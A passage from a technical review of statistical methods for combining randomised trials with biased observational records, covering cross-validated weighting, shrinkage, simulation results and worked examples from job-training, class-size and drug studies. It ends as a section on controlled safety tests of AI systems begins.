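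An analyst could therefore reasonably publish a combined estimate next to the trial's own interval. To justify a narrow interval around the combined estimate, the analyst would need to argue separately that the bias is well below the trial's standard error.

### Guarantees for the cross-validated estimate

Yang and colleagues prove that cross-validation cannot go badly wrong in large trials. If N is the number of people in the trial, their Corollary 2 gives

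mean squared error ≤ C′/N

for some constant C′, whatever the bias of the record. The trial alone also has an error of a constant divided by N, so the corollary guarantees that the combined estimate is at worst a fixed number of times less accurate. It does not guarantee any improvement. In the worked example, the errors with the chosen λ at biases of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 were 0.3/N, 0.8/N, 1.5/N and 1.0/N. A bound of 2/N covers all four, including the case where combining made the estimate about 50% worse.

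The corollary follows from Theorem 1, which bounds the error in a single trial instead of the average. As printed, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

squared error ≤ C′ × max{log(1/δ)/N, 1}

The "max" in the printed bound must be a misprint for "min". The maximum is never below 1, so the bound as printed would never fall below C′, even with millions of participants. The proof shows that the squared error is at most a constant times log(1/δ)/N and also never exceeds a fixed constant, so the smaller of the two terms is the bound. With that change, the corollary follows. The paper's public record lists a single version, dated 1 November 2025, and Yang and colleagues' project page cites the 2025 preprint.

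Several conditions limit what "whatever the bias" means:

- The trial's estimate has to behave like an average, with an error of order 1/√N.
- The parameters have to lie in a bounded range. This also bounds the bias, and C′ depends on the size of the range.
- The observational loss has to curve upwards by at least some minimum amount in every direction, and C′ can grow as this minimum shrinks. If treatment is rare in the record, the loss is nearly flat in the direction of the treatment effect, so the guarantee may be weak.
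- The number of folds K can be at most a constant times √N/(log N)^1.5, which rules out leaving out one person at a time.

The paper gives no numerical value for the constant in the last condition. If the constant were 1, five folds would require a trial of about 27,000 people. Five folds may well be safe in much smaller trials, but the theorem does not establish this for a trial of 100 people.

Theorem 3 limits every robust rule in the simple case of estimating a mean from normally distributed outcomes with a variance of 1. A rule is robust here if its error is at most c₁/N for every bias between −1 and 1. The theorem shows that, however large the record is, any robust rule has an error of at least c₂/N for some value of the truth, *even when the record has no bias*. As with intervals, a rule that is safe in situation B must still give the trial some weight in situation A, so it keeps some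 of the trial's noise.

A robust rule can therefore reduce the error by at most a constant factor. In the worked example, cross-validation cut the error at zero bias from 0.010 to 0.003, while an analyst who knew the record was unbiased could have cut it to 0.0001.

This is consistent with the result for anchored thresholding, whose error at zero bias can shrink much faster than 1/N if the record is large enough. Anchored thresholding is not robust in this sense, because its worst error is of order log N divided by N. In the proof of Theorem 3, c₂ falls exponentially as c₁ rises, so a rule that accepts a somewhat larger loss in bad cases can gain far more in good ones. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on how much risk one is willing to take in relying on the record.

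### Several effects at once

The no-free-lunch result applies to estimating a single number. Stein's work leads to a different answer when there are three or more numbers and the analyst cares only about their total squared error. In that case, Oberst and colleagues note that shrinkage estimators always beat the trial alone. These estimators pull all the trial's estimates towards other values by an amount that depends on the data.

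Suppose a trial has ten age groups of 100 people each, and a huge observational record also gives a mean for each group. The standard James–Stein rule moves every trial mean towards the record's mean by the fraction 8v/S, where 8 is the number of groups minus two, v is the variance of each trial mean, and S is the sum of the ten squared differences between the trial and record means. If the record is unbiased in all ten groups, the expected total squared error falls from 10v to 2v.

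The improvement applies only to the total error. As Oberst and colleagues point out, shrinkage does not dominate the trial for any particular effect. If the record is unbiased in nine groups and off by three standard errors in the tenth, the total error falls from 10v to about 6v. The error in each of the nine groups drops to about 0.35v, but in the tenth it rises to about 2.8v. A health service that wants good estimates on average might accept this, but a doctor who treats only patients in the tenth group would be better off with the trial estimate.

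### Several estimates of one effect

More estimates of the *same* effect can also help, if their biases differ enough to cancel. *Shrinkage through multiple identifiability* (García Meixide and Ríos Insua, 2026) averages many estimates that rest on different assumptions, such as different comparison groups or different ways of adjusting for characteristics. It weights each estimate by 1/(its variance + τ²), where τ² measures how much the estimates disagree beyond chance.

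They prove that the average converges on the true effect in two cases. In the first, every estimate is valid, and the number of estimates can stay fixed. In the second, individual estimates are biased, but the biases are independent and centred on zero, the number of estimates grows, and no single estimate dominates the weights. With 100 precise estimates whose biases have a standard deviation of 0.3, the bias in an equal-weight average is typically about 0.03. But if the biases are centred on 0.2, the average stays about 0.2 too high however many estimates the analyst adds.

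The second case is a concern for observational data, because confounding often pushes every estimate the same way. In both the wellness programme and the influenza study, the people who took up the treatment were healthier to begin with, and ten more data sets of the same kind would probably have the same bias. When the biases are not centred on zero, García Meixide and Ríos Insua offer neither a consistent estimate nor a confidence interval for the effect. They can still predict the range in which another estimate of the same kind would fall, but that range may not contain the true effect.

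Their example comes from the job-training trial that Yang and colleagues also used, where the benchmark estimate is $1,794 a year. Averaging 11 estimates from the trial and from adjusted survey comparisons gave $1,552. Adding four unadjusted survey comparisons lowered the average to $589, but it also sharply raised τ, which was at least a sign that something was wrong.

The reported gains in precision are less convincing. Combining three estimates based on the trial alone supposedly cut the standard error from $671 to $389. This is almost exactly 671/√3, the standard error expected from combining three *independent* estimates, but all three used the same participants and must be strongly correlated. In the paper's simulations, 90% intervals that ignored this kind of correlation contained the true value as little as 33% of the time.

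A more promising approach is to measure the bias with outside data. García Meixide and Ríos Insua describe work by Wu and colleagues (2026), who combine one experiment with many independent observational studies. Wu and colleagues learn the typical size of the biases from calibration studies, in which the true effect is zero and any effect found is therefore bias or chance. The comparison of death rates before the influenza season worked similarly. Calibration studies can provide the information about B that a small trial cannot, provided that their biases resemble those of the study in question.

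## How the combining rules perform in simulations

No combining rule is most accurate at every level of bias, so an analyst needs to know how much accuracy each rule gains when the bias is small and loses when it is larger. The proofs mostly don't show this because they omit constant factors. In a simulation, researchers set the true effect and the bias, generate thousands of trials and records, and measure each rule's error directly.

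### The rival rules

The rules below use the trial variance v, the observational variance w, and D, which is the record's mean minus the trial's mean.

- Test then pool: divide D by its standard error, √(v + w). If the result lies between −1.96 and 1.96, pool the sources with λ = v/(v + w). Otherwise use the trial alone.
- Plug-in rule: set λ = v/(D² + v + w), which is the formula for the best λ with D² in place of the unknown b². Oberst and colleagues call this the reference estimator.
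- Adaptive linear weights: set λ = v/(D²/n^β + v + w), where n is the sample size and β is a positive number that the analyst chooses. Dividing D² by n^β increases the record's weight. With n = 100 and β = 0.25, D² counts for about a third of its value.
- Shrinkage across strata: this works like the James–Stein rule for several groups, but with λ = Kv/S, up to a maximum of 1, where K is the number of groups and S is again the sum of the squared differences. With a single group, λ = v/D².
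- Anchored thresholding: move D t standard errors towards zero, subtract it from the record's mean, and pool.
- ES-CVTMLE (experiment-selector cross-validated targeted maximum likelihood estimation): add the estimated variance to the estimated squared bias, once for the trial alone and once for the pooled data, and use whichever has the lower total. It makes this choice separately in each fold, so cross-validation here selects a data set instead of setting λ on a scale from 0 to 1.

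For a plain mean, and ignoring the folds, ES-CVTMLE pools whenever D is smaller than its standard error, which makes it a test-then-pool rule with a cut-off of 1 instead of 1.96. If the analyst leaves out one person at a time, the cross-validated weight is almost exactly v/D² with a maximum of 1, the same as shrinkage with a single group.

The next table applies the rules to the invented data from earlier, in which a trial of 100 people has a mean of 0.50 and the record has a mean of 0.70. The other columns give each rule's mean squared error divided by that of the trial alone, so a figure below 1 is an improvement. The calculation assumes normally distributed outcomes and a record so large that w is zero.

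| Rule | Estimate from the invented data | Bias 0 | Bias 0.1 | Bias 0.3 | Bias 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-CVTMLE, without folds | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.11 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| Plug-in rule | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 1.24 | 1.03 |
| Shrinkage, one group | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 1.41 | 1.03 |
| Cross-validation, five folds | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 1.48 | 1.04 |
| Test then pool | 0.50 | 0.28 | 1.26 | 1.95 | 1.00 |
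| Adaptive linear weights, β = 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 1.72 | 1.16 |
| Anchored thresholding, t = 1.07 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 2.08 | 2.14 |

The rules that gain most from an unbiased record tend to lose most at a bias of 0.3. Test then pool looks like a poor choice here because it gains about as much as cross-validation at zero bias but loses at a bias of 0.1, where cross-validation still gains. Its estimate is also unstable. If the record's mean had been 0.69 instead of 0.70, D would have passed the test and the estimate would have jumped from 0.50 to 0.69.

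### Performance curves

Each row of the table gives four points on what Oberst and colleagues call a performance curve, which plots a rule's error, divided by the error of the trial alone, against the unknown bias. A typical curve starts below 1, rises above 1 at moderate biases and then falls back towards 1 as the bias becomes obvious. It first crosses 1 at the bias threshold, the largest bias at which combining still helps.

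These curves cover sample sizes from 500 to 4,000 and many combinations of the two estimates' variances and correlation. For each combination, 10,000 data sets were simulated and the bias was varied from 0 to 1.5 in steps of 0.002.

The setting described in most detail has n = 1,000 and a variance of 1 in both sources. Because the record is no larger than the trial, even an unbiased record can at most halve the error. The plug-in rule kept helping at higher bias than any other rule compared, up to about 0.06, or roughly two standard errors of the trial. Every rule except anchored thresholding did worst at a bias between 0.10 and 0.15.

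At a bias of 0.10, pooling the two sources would triple the trial's error, but a test at the usual 5% level would miss the bias in about 39% of trials. At 0.15, pooling would multiply the error by six, and the test would still miss the bias in 8% of trials. The squared bias in this range is 10 to 22 times the trial's variance, although the paper describes the two as being of the same order. A bias can therefore be several times the trial's standard error and still go undetected often enough to harm the combined estimate.

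In every setting, the plug-in rule had a higher threshold than every rival at the tuning values chosen in advance, although anchored thresholding had a slightly higher threshold at some other values of t. No rival had both a better best case and a better worst case than the plug-in rule. When λ was not capped at 1, shrinkage did not beat the trial at any level of bias in the setting with n = 1,000, because a small D could make λ very large.

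The plug-in rule is fairly safe because it limits how far the record can move the estimate. The distance moved is λ × D, or vD/(D² + v + w). This is greatest when D equals its standard error, where it is at most half the trial's standard error. The rule's root mean squared error is therefore at most 1.5 times the trial's. Squaring this gives 2.25, the worst-case ratio of mean squared errors that Oberst and colleagues prove for independent sources with known variances. The losses in the table are much smaller.

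A bias threshold is hard to interpret as a bare number, so they also expressed one as a strength of confounding. They simulated data resembling SPRINT, a trial that compared two blood-pressure targets, with 9,361 people in the trial and 100,000 in the observational record. In the simulated record, patients with chronic kidney disease were more likely to receive the intensive treatment, and the analyst could not see who had the disease. The plug-in rule improved on the trial alone as long as the disease multiplied the odds of intensive treatment by less than about 2.7. With stronger confounding, it performed about as well as the trial alone.

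The tolerable amount of confounding fell slightly as the simulated record grew. In the worked example, the plug-in rule's threshold likewise falls from about two standard errors of the trial when the sources are equally noisy to about 1.5 when w is zero. A larger record gets more weight at any given D, so its bias does more harm.

### Wider comparisons and confidence intervals

Lin and colleagues compared a wider set of methods on a trial of 300 people and observational data on 1,200, with a hidden factor affecting both treatment and outcome. Among the methods with a trade-off, combining usually reduced the error when the bias was below about two standard errors of the trial. They call the range from about two to five standard errors the "danger zone". The ranking of these methods by error reversed exactly after the curves crossed 1, much as in the table above.

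The simulations also measured coverage, which is how often each method's 95% confidence interval contained the true effect. The power likelihood, a Bayesian method that discounts the observational data by raising their likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, shortened the intervals by almost 45% when those data were unbiased. At the level of bias where it performed worst, however, its coverage was below 60%. The plug-in rule and ES-CVTMLE shortened the intervals less but kept coverage closer to 95%. The proofs predict this trade-off between shorter intervals and reliable coverage.

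Two methods that model the bias as a function of patients' characteristics did not reduce the error in the average treatment effect at any level of bias. Averaged over the trial's participants, their corrected estimates returned to the trial's own estimate. Lin and colleagues advise against anchored thresholding because its extra error never disappears.

ES-CVTMLE can also measure confounding with a negative control outcome, an outcome that the treatment cannot affect, such as deaths before the influenza season. With a control that captured 10/11 of the variation in the hidden factor, ES-CVTMLE beat the plug-in rule throughout and kept its coverage at about 95%. Its worst-case error rose and its coverage fell when the control captured only 1/11 of that variation, or none. A poor control differs little between treated and untreated people even when confounding is strong, so the method underestimates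 the bias. A negative control is therefore worth adding only if the analyst has good reason to think it shares the main outcome's confounders.

### Simulations of the cross-validated weight

Yang and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations for each setting. In the simplest, they estimated a mean with a true value of 0.5, leaving out one person at a time. The biased record stopped being useful at a bias of about 0.125 when outcomes had a variance of 1, and at about 1.25 when the variance was 100. The larger variance made the trial's standard error ten times as large, so both thresholds were the same multiple of the standard error.

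Their linear simulations, which estimate a treatment effect while adjusting for personal characteristics, show the same scaling. Cross-validation gave the most accurate estimates up to a bias of about 0.5 with 50 people in the trial, and up to about 0.1 with 1,000. With 20 times as many people, the larger trial had a standard error about 4.5 times smaller, and the threshold shrank by a similar factor. An analyst therefore has to convert a bias threshold from one trial into standard errors before applying it to another.

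The more useful comparison for cross-validation is with the trial alone. The paper emphasises that cross-validation consistently beat at least one of the two single sources, but even a fixed λ of 0.5 would do that, because the mean squared error of an average of two estimates is never larger than that of the worse one.

The comparison with a t-test is not evidence against test then pool, because the baseline appears to have reversed that rule. According to the paper's appendix, the baseline used the trial alone when the test found *no* significant difference between the sources, and pooled them when it did. This could be a slip in the text, but the results suggest that the simulation ran this way, because cross-validation is reported to beat the baseline when the bias is large. Test then pool would almost always detect a large bias and return the trial's estimate, so it would be very hard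 to beat there.

Cross-validation had a more serious problem when the trial was small (50 people) and the bias was extreme (200). It chose a λ above 0.1 in only a handful of the 5,000 runs, but those runs inflated the average error. In these simulations 20% of the people in the record were treated, so a λ of about 0.5 would give the record a share of about 14% and put the estimate about 28 away from the truth. One such run in 5,000 would add about 0.15 to the mean squared error, nearly twice the error of an ideally adjusted trial of that size.

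One likely cause is that each held-out fold had only 10 people, too few for a reliable regression adjustment, so a fold's estimate could occasionally be far off. With 1,000 people in the trial, the chosen λ was consistently zero at large biases. Yang and colleagues argue that a bias this extreme is very unlikely in carefully collected data, which is reasonable given that the true effect is only 0.5. An analyst with a very small trial could guard against the problem by not combining the sources when they obviously disagree.

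### Using the record only for predictions

All the rules above let the record's average enter the estimate, and its bias enters with it. An alternative is to use the record only to predict outcomes. Jung and Yang (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation*, train a model on the record to predict each trial participant's outcome with and without the treatment. They then calculate a score for each participant. If the trial treats half of its participants, the scores are

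treated person: predicted effect + 2 × (outcome − predicted outcome with treatment)

untreated person: predicted effect − 2 × (outcome − predicted outcome without treatment)

The average score is an unbiased estimate of the average treatment effect, however bad the predictions are. Suppose a person's outcome would be 12 with the treatment and 7 without it, so the effect is 5. If the model predicts 9 and 5, the score is 10 if the person is treated and 0 if untreated, and these average to 5. If the model predicts 12 and 8, the scores are 4 and 6, which also average to 5. Random assignment removes the bias in both cases, and better predictions reduce the scatter.

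Jung and Yang blend predictions from the record with those of a model trained on part of the trial, choosing the blend with the lowest estimated variance. They also adjust for who happened to be in the trial by comparing the average predicted effect among its participants with the average in the record. This adjustment can remove only noise from differences in the effect between people. That noise made up 2% to 10% of the variance in their main simulations, and most of the gain came from the better predictions.

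The simulations used one fully artificial design and two benchmarks, IHDP and ACIC 2016, that combine real personal characteristics with simulated treatments and outcomes. The trials had 300 to 3,000 people, and the heavily confounded records had 15,000. Across 45 settings with 1,000 repetitions each, the method's mean squared error was 0.40 to 1.00 times that of the trial alone. Pooling all the data gave errors 8.6 to 184 times as large as the trial's. The method's gain was the same at every level of confounding tested. Its intervals covered the true value 94% to 96% of the time and were 63% to 99% as wide as the trial's.

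The gain was largest in small trials. With 300 people the error ratio was between 0.45 and 0.60, and with 3,000 it was between 0.77 and 1.00. A large trial has enough data to train a good prediction model by itself, so the record adds little. This fits the earlier result that, without assumptions about the bias, the record's outcomes cannot improve precision in large samples.

Part of the reported gain comes from a weak comparison. The main trial-only estimate used a third of the trial at a time to train its model. Compared with a trial-only estimate that uses two thirds, the method's error ratio in trials of 300 rises to 0.70–0.76 on the artificial design and 0.63–0.65 on IHDP, though it falls to about 0.4 on ACIC. In one additional setting, where the effect varied greatly between people and the record had a different mix of patients, the method did 6% worse than using a trial of 3,000 people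 alone. Simpler rules also beat it when the record was almost unconfounded, because they use the record's average directly.

Methods that are safe from confounding can also fail to improve the estimate. In prognostic-score adjustment, a related method, the analyst adds predictions from the observational data to the trial's regression as an extra characteristic. Lin and colleagues found no gain when the outcome was a linear function of characteristics already in the regression. When the relationship was strongly curved and the same in both sources, the root mean squared error fell by 16%, but it rose by 77% when only the trial had the curve, because the predictions added noise to a small trial.

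When the record contains a different mix of patients from the trial, Jung and Yang's method has to reweight the record to match the trial, and a poor model for the weights introduces bias. Jung and Yang therefore calibrate the weights so that the average predicted effect in the weighted record equals the average in the trial. They tested this on trial and record populations that differed in a way the weighting model could not represent.

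Without calibration, coverage was 76% to 94%, and in trials of 900 or more people the error was 1.13 to 2.24 times that of the trial alone. Coverage was lowest in the largest trials, because their intervals were narrow while much of the bias remained. With calibration, coverage was 94% to 96%.

### How large real biases are

Researchers choose the biases in these simulations, and their choices largely determine which method looks best. Jung and Yang's main designs have heavy confounding, which favours a method that keeps the observational data's average out of the estimate. With almost no confounding, the ranking reverses. A simulation can show that a rule fails at a bias of three standard errors, but not how often observational data in medicine or economics have such a bias.

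In the workplace wellness study, the observational estimates for the four outcomes differed from the trial's by about 2.1 to 3.2 of the trial's standard errors after adjustment. If the true biases were this large, most combining rules would do worse than the trial alone for all four outcomes. But these differences include the trial's own noise, so the true biases could be smaller or larger.

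## Tests on real trials with matching records

Researchers can measure real biases by replacing a completed trial's control group with people from a survey and seeing how far the estimate moves. The economist Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 with a job-training trial, and economists have tested new methods on his data ever since. Yang and colleagues used his data as their main example with real data.

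### The job-training trial

The trial was the National Supported Work Demonstration, which randomly assigned people to job training or a control group between 1975 and 1977. The outcome is earnings in 1978. Yang and colleagues analyse a subset that Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba chose in 1999. It contains 185 treated men and 260 controls, all under 55 and with known earnings for 1974, 1975 and 1978. More than 70% were unemployed in 1974, and most had no high-school degree.

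The treated men earned about $6,300 on average in 1978 and the controls about $4,600, a difference of $1,794. The standard error is $658, so the 95% interval runs from about $500 to $3,080.

The observational comparison keeps the treated men but takes its controls from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), a survey of US households. These 2,490 controls earned $21,600 on average, so the estimated effect of the training becomes −$15,205. The confounding is obvious, because the trial recruited men with poor work histories and the survey covered ordinary households.

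Adjustment removes much of the bias. Adjusting for earnings in 1975 raises the PSID estimate to −$582. Adjusting for age, schooling, race, marriage, and earnings and employment in both 1974 and 1975 raises it to $4. The Current Population Survey (CPS), with about 16,000 comparison people, gives −$8,498 without adjustment and $1,066 after adjusting for all the variables.

Yang and colleagues tried eight regression models with six comparison groups: the two surveys and four subgroups that were more like the men in the trial. The 48 survey-based estimates ranged from −$15,205 to $1,377. Every one was below the trial's estimate from the same model, so averaging them would not have cancelled the bias.

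### The cross-validated estimates

The next table shows the results for the two full surveys. The cross-validated figures are averages over 5,000 random splits into five folds. The last column shows how far the estimate moved from the trial's result towards the records' result.

| Controls and adjustment | Trial alone | Records alone | Everything pooled | Cross-validated | Average λ | Distance moved |
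|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSID, none | $1,794 | −$15,205 | −$13,598 | $1,761 | 0.0 | 0.2% |
| PSID, 1975 earnings | $1,750 | −$582 | −$162 | $1,511 | 0.6 | 10% |
| PSID, all | $1,671 | $4 | $741 | $1,282 | 0.8 | 23% |
| CPS, none | $1,794 | −$8,498 | −$8,333 | $1,740 | 0.3 | 0.5% |
| CPS, 1975 earnings | $1,750 | −$78 | −$17 | $1,465 | 0.9 | 16% |
| CPS, all | $1,671 | $1,066 | $1,148 | $1,162 | 1.0 | 84% |

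The method clearly detected the worst records and gave them almost no weight. It gave the records more weight as the adjustment improved, though much less than one would expect from λ. With PSID controls and full adjustment, a λ of 0.8 moved the combined estimate only 23% of the way from the trial estimate to the estimate from the records.

Yang and colleagues report that the method comes closer to the trial's estimate than the records alone do in all 48 configurations, and closer than pooling does in 30 of them. They use this closeness as their measure of accuracy, but acknowledge that the trial's estimate contains error too.

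This measure greatly favours any method that stays near the trial. The cross-validated estimate lies between the trial estimate and the one from the records, so it must be closer to the trial than the records are. Using the trial alone would give a distance of zero and win all 48 comparisons.

The comparison with pooling is more informative, because pooling can also give estimates close to the trial's, though it did so mainly with the subgroups. One subgroup, PSID-3, contains only 128 men, so the trial's 260 controls make up most of the pool. With full adjustment on PSID-3, pooling gave $1,710 and cross-validation gave $1,159, against $1,671 for the trial. With the full PSID sample, cross-validation was closer to the trial than pooling was for all eight models, often by thousands of dollars. Cross-validation is therefore a good safeguard against a large and badly biased record, but these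 results don't show that it improves on the trial.

The trial's estimate is also a weak benchmark. Its 95% interval easily includes the fully adjusted CPS estimate of $1,066, so we can't tell whether the cross-validated $1,162 or the trial's $1,671 is nearer the truth. The subset isn't perfectly balanced either, since about 71% of the treated men had no degree, compared with 83% of the controls, a gap of roughly three standard errors.

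### The same treated men in both samples

The records in this test are not independent of the trial, because the same 185 treated men appear in both. Cross-validation holds out one fold of the trial but keeps all the observational records, so the held-out treated men still influence the estimate from the records. If a fold happens to contain treated men with high earnings, that estimate is also slightly too high, and the records seem to predict the fold better than they should.

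The unadjusted CPS estimate has a standard error of $582, nearly all of which comes from the treated men, because the average of 16,000 survey controls is very precise. The trial estimate uses the same treated men and has a standard error of $658. Subtracting the squares and taking the square root gives a standard error of about $307 for the average of the trial's controls.

If the survey controls were off by $580, the ideal share for the records would be 307²/(307² + 580²), or about 22%. But if the treated men are in both samples, the expected five-fold score is lowest at a share of 100%. That share would give a root mean squared error of about $820, compared with $658 for the trial alone.

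An analyst could avoid this by also removing the held-out treated men from the records, or by combining only the averages of the two control groups, as Yang and colleagues do in their introductory example. In that example, the chosen λ was always zero or close to zero with unadjusted PSID controls.

### Synthetic data with a known answer

Measuring accuracy properly requires knowing the true effect, so Yang and colleagues fitted linear models to the real trial and records and used them to generate new data with random noise. In the generated data, the trial's estimate is right on average, and the bias in the records is about equal to the gap between the trial's and the records' estimates in the real data. The table orders the six settings by that bias, measured in standard errors of the trial's estimate.

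| Controls and adjustment | Bias of the records | Error of the trial alone | Error with cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPS, all | 0.9 | $647 | $617 |
| PSID, all | 2.6 | $647 | $734 |
| CPS, 1975 earnings | 2.8 | $646 | $768 |
| PSID, 1975 earnings | 3.6 | $646 | $748 |
| CPS, none | 16 | $648 | $655 |
| PSID, none | 26 | $648 | $652 |

The errors are root mean squared errors. Cross-validation beat the trial alone in only one of the six settings, with a 9% lower mean squared error. The bias in that setting was smaller than one standard error. Cross-validation's mean squared error was 29% to 41% higher than the trial's in the three settings with a bias of 2.6 to 3.6 standard errors, and 1% to 2% higher where the bias was very large. The simulated performance curves show the same rise and fall, but the biases here come from a real trial and real surveys.

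In the three middle settings, cross-validation also made the estimates more variable. Their standard deviation was between $690 and $718, compared with about $646 for the trial alone. Combining the data is meant to make estimates less variable in exchange for some bias, but here it increased both variability and bias, probably because the chosen λ varied a lot from one data set to the next.

Yang and colleagues reasonably attribute the losses to the large bias of these records and the small size of the trial. The method did much better against pooling, with a lower error in all six settings. Yang and colleagues appear to have generated the two samples separately. If so, the results don't reflect the problem of treated men appearing in both samples.

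### Repeating drug trials with insurance records

Researchers need many trials, each with a matching record, to learn how often records are good enough to help. The RCT DUPLICATE initiative creates such pairs in medicine by imitating published drug trials with insurance claims data. Chen, Zhang and Ye use an example from it to illustrate their results on how much combining the data can improve an estimate.

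Their main set-up differs from the LaLonde test because it estimates the effect among the patients in the records, so the analyst has to reweight the trial patients to resemble them. Analysts usually calculate these weights from each person's chance of being in the trial. If the trial has 500 patients and the records cover 500,000, that chance is close to zero for nearly everyone, which breaks an assumption behind the usual method.

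Chen, Zhang and Ye avoid this problem by drawing a random subset of the records that is as large as the trial. They use this subset to calculate the weights and estimate the treatment effect from the remaining records.

Reweighting can adjust only for recorded characteristics. Insurance claims may lack details such as smoking or disease severity, so the reweighted trial could itself be a biased standard for judging the records.

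### Correcting the records with the trial

Instead of weighting, one can estimate the bias in the records and subtract it. This helps little when estimating the average effect in the trial's own population, because the correction reintroduces the trial's noise. It is more useful when the records contain something the trial lacks, such as other kinds of people or later outcomes.

*Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding* (Kallus, Puli and Shalit, 2018) uses this approach to estimate how an effect varies with people's characteristics. The method has three steps.

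1. Fit a model to the records that predicts the difference between treated and untreated people with given characteristics. The model can be very flexible, and confounding will bias it.
2. Give each trial participant a score whose average is the true effect. If the trial treats half its participants, the score is twice the outcome for a treated person and minus twice the outcome for an untreated one. Subtract the model's prediction from the score, and fit a straight line to what is left.
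3. Add that line to the model's predictions for everyone, including people unlike those in the trial.

Suppose the trial covers ages 30 to 50, and the records overstate the effect by 1 at age 30 and by 3 at age 50. Extending the line to age 60 gives an overstatement of 4. If the records show an effect of 8 at that age, the corrected effect is 4. But if the bias stops growing at 50, the corrected effect should be 5, and no data from the trial could reveal the mistake.

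Kallus and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true effects as both samples grow, provided the bias is linear in the recorded characteristics. They argue that this is a weaker assumption than the usual one of no hidden confounding, because zero bias is a special case of linear bias. Linearity is still a strong assumption for people far outside the trial's range.

One test of the method used data from the Tennessee STAR experiment, which began in 1985 and randomly assigned pupils to small classes of 13 to 17 or regular classes of 22 to 25. The data covered 4,218 first-grade pupils, 1,805 of them in small classes, and the outcome was a total test score. The trial sample was a random 10% to 50% of the pupils at rural and inner-city schools.

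Kallus and colleagues then built a confounded record from the other pupils at those schools and all pupils at urban and suburban schools. They kept every pupil in a regular class but only the lower-scoring half of those in small classes. They also hid the type of school from the analysis. The record therefore made small classes look much worse than they were.

The corrected estimates were consistently closer to the benchmark than estimates from either sample alone, and they improved as the trial sample grew, so the method can correct a severe bias. However, removing the top half of the treated pupils may lower the apparent effect by a similar amount for most kinds of pupil. A straight line can easily correct that kind of bias, but real confounding could be much less regular.

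### Using short-term results to correct long-term ones

Trials often end before the outcome of most interest occurs. STAR recorded test scores in the early grades, while school districts also have records of later scores and graduation. *The Experimental Selection Correction Estimator* (Athey, Chetty and Imbens, 2025) uses the bias in the estimate for a short-term outcome to correct the estimate for a long-term one.

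The calculation is easiest to follow in an earlier version of the work, *Using Experiments to Correct for Selection in Observational Studies* (Athey, Chetty and Imbens, 2019). It combines data on 6,027 pupils from STAR with records on more than a million pupils in New York. One point on the score scale is about one standard deviation.

| Effect of a small class | Estimate (standard error) |
|---|---|
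| Third-grade score, STAR | +0.157 (0.028) |
| Third-grade score, New York records | −0.048 (0.002) |
| Eighth-grade score, New York records | −0.074 (0.003) |
| Eighth-grade score, New York records, corrected | +0.061 (0.018) |

In New York, small classes appear to harm pupils, perhaps because schools place weaker pupils in them. Athey and colleagues use the STAR results to predict each New York pupil's third-grade score from class size and background. The difference between the actual and predicted scores measures how strong or weak the pupil was for reasons not in the records. They then control for this difference when estimating the effect of class size on eighth-grade scores.

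The result can be roughly checked by hand. The third-grade estimate in New York is 0.205 lower than the one in STAR. A one-point difference in the third-grade measure goes with a difference of 0.64 in the eighth-grade score, so the eighth-grade estimate should be about 0.64 × 0.205 = 0.13 too low. Adding 0.13 to −0.074 gives about 0.06.

The standard error also comes almost entirely from STAR, since 0.64 × 0.028 = 0.018. The New York records supply the link between early and late scores, but STAR limits the accuracy of the bias correction, so adding more pupils from New York would hardly make the corrected estimate more precise.

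The correction assumes that the hidden factors that distort the comparison of early scores are the same ones that distort the comparison of later scores. Athey and colleagues call this assumption latent unconfoundedness. It would fail if, for instance, schools with small third-grade classes tended to send their pupils to worse middle schools, because that would lower the pupils' eighth-grade scores but not their third-grade scores.

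The method also assumes that small classes have the same effect in New York as in Tennessee, once the analyst has adjusted for recorded characteristics. The data can't confirm this. If the true third-grade effect in New York were 0.05, for example, the same arithmetic would give a corrected eighth-grade effect of about −0.01 instead of +0.06.

In the 2025 version, Athey and colleagues report that the corrected estimates for test scores match the STAR results, while adding ordinary controls left the biased estimates unchanged. The match is convincing only for scores that they did not use in the correction. They also estimate that classes 25% smaller in third grade raise the high-school graduation rate by 0.7 percentage points. This estimate depends on the assumption that the same hidden factors affect test scores and graduation.

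### Outside control groups in medicine

Medical researchers face a version of the LaLonde problem when they add control patients from hospital records or earlier studies to a trial. These patients can be valuable when a disease is rare or when few people would agree to go without the new treatment.

*Externally Controlled Trials*, the 2026 review of these methods, warned that a single weight for the whole outside group cannot pick out the comparable patients in it. The LaLonde subgroups show how much that selection can matter. The unadjusted estimate was −$15,205 with all the PSID controls, −$3,647 with only those out of work in 1976, and +$1,070 with only those out of work in both 1975 and 1976. For the same three groups, the average λ was 0.0, 0.1 and 0.9. Selection removed about 96% of the gap to the trial, but the smaller group also raised the standard error of the records' estimate from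 $657 to $890.

In the example from the 2026 review by Qiu and colleagues, kidney disease mattered because it could change how two drugs compare. When outside patients serve only as controls, a characteristic that doesn't change the treatment's effect can still cause bias if it influences how untreated patients fare and is more common in one group than the other.

Outside controls also have a limited benefit because they add no information about the treated group. In the job-training trial, the treated men account for nearly 80% of the variance of the estimated effect, so even perfect survey controls could have lowered the standard error only from $658 to about $580.

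Researchers who plan to use outside controls can gain more by assigning more of their own patients to the treatment. The next table shows this for an invented trial of 300 patients, in which outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 and the outside group is very large. The last column gives the bias in the outside group that a standard 5% test would detect in 80% of trials.

| Treated / control patients | Variance, trial alone | Variance with perfect outside controls | Detectable bias |
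|---|---|---|---|
| 150 / 150 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.23 |
| 200 / 100 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.28 |
| 250 / 50 | 0.024 | 0.004 | 0.40 |
| 300 / 0 | no estimate | 0.003 | none |

Moving patients from the control group to the treatment group makes a good outside group more valuable, but leaves fewer randomised controls for detecting a bad one. If no randomised controls remain, cross-validation can't check the outside group, and researchers have to justify using it entirely from what they know about the disease and the records.

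## What controlled safety tests of AI systems measure

In the job-training and drug examples, randomised controls provided the trusted data for checking the other source. Controlled safety tests are the obvious candidate for the same role with AI systems, but they are much more reliable for some comparisons than for measuring how often a system misbehaves.

### What evaluators fix and vary

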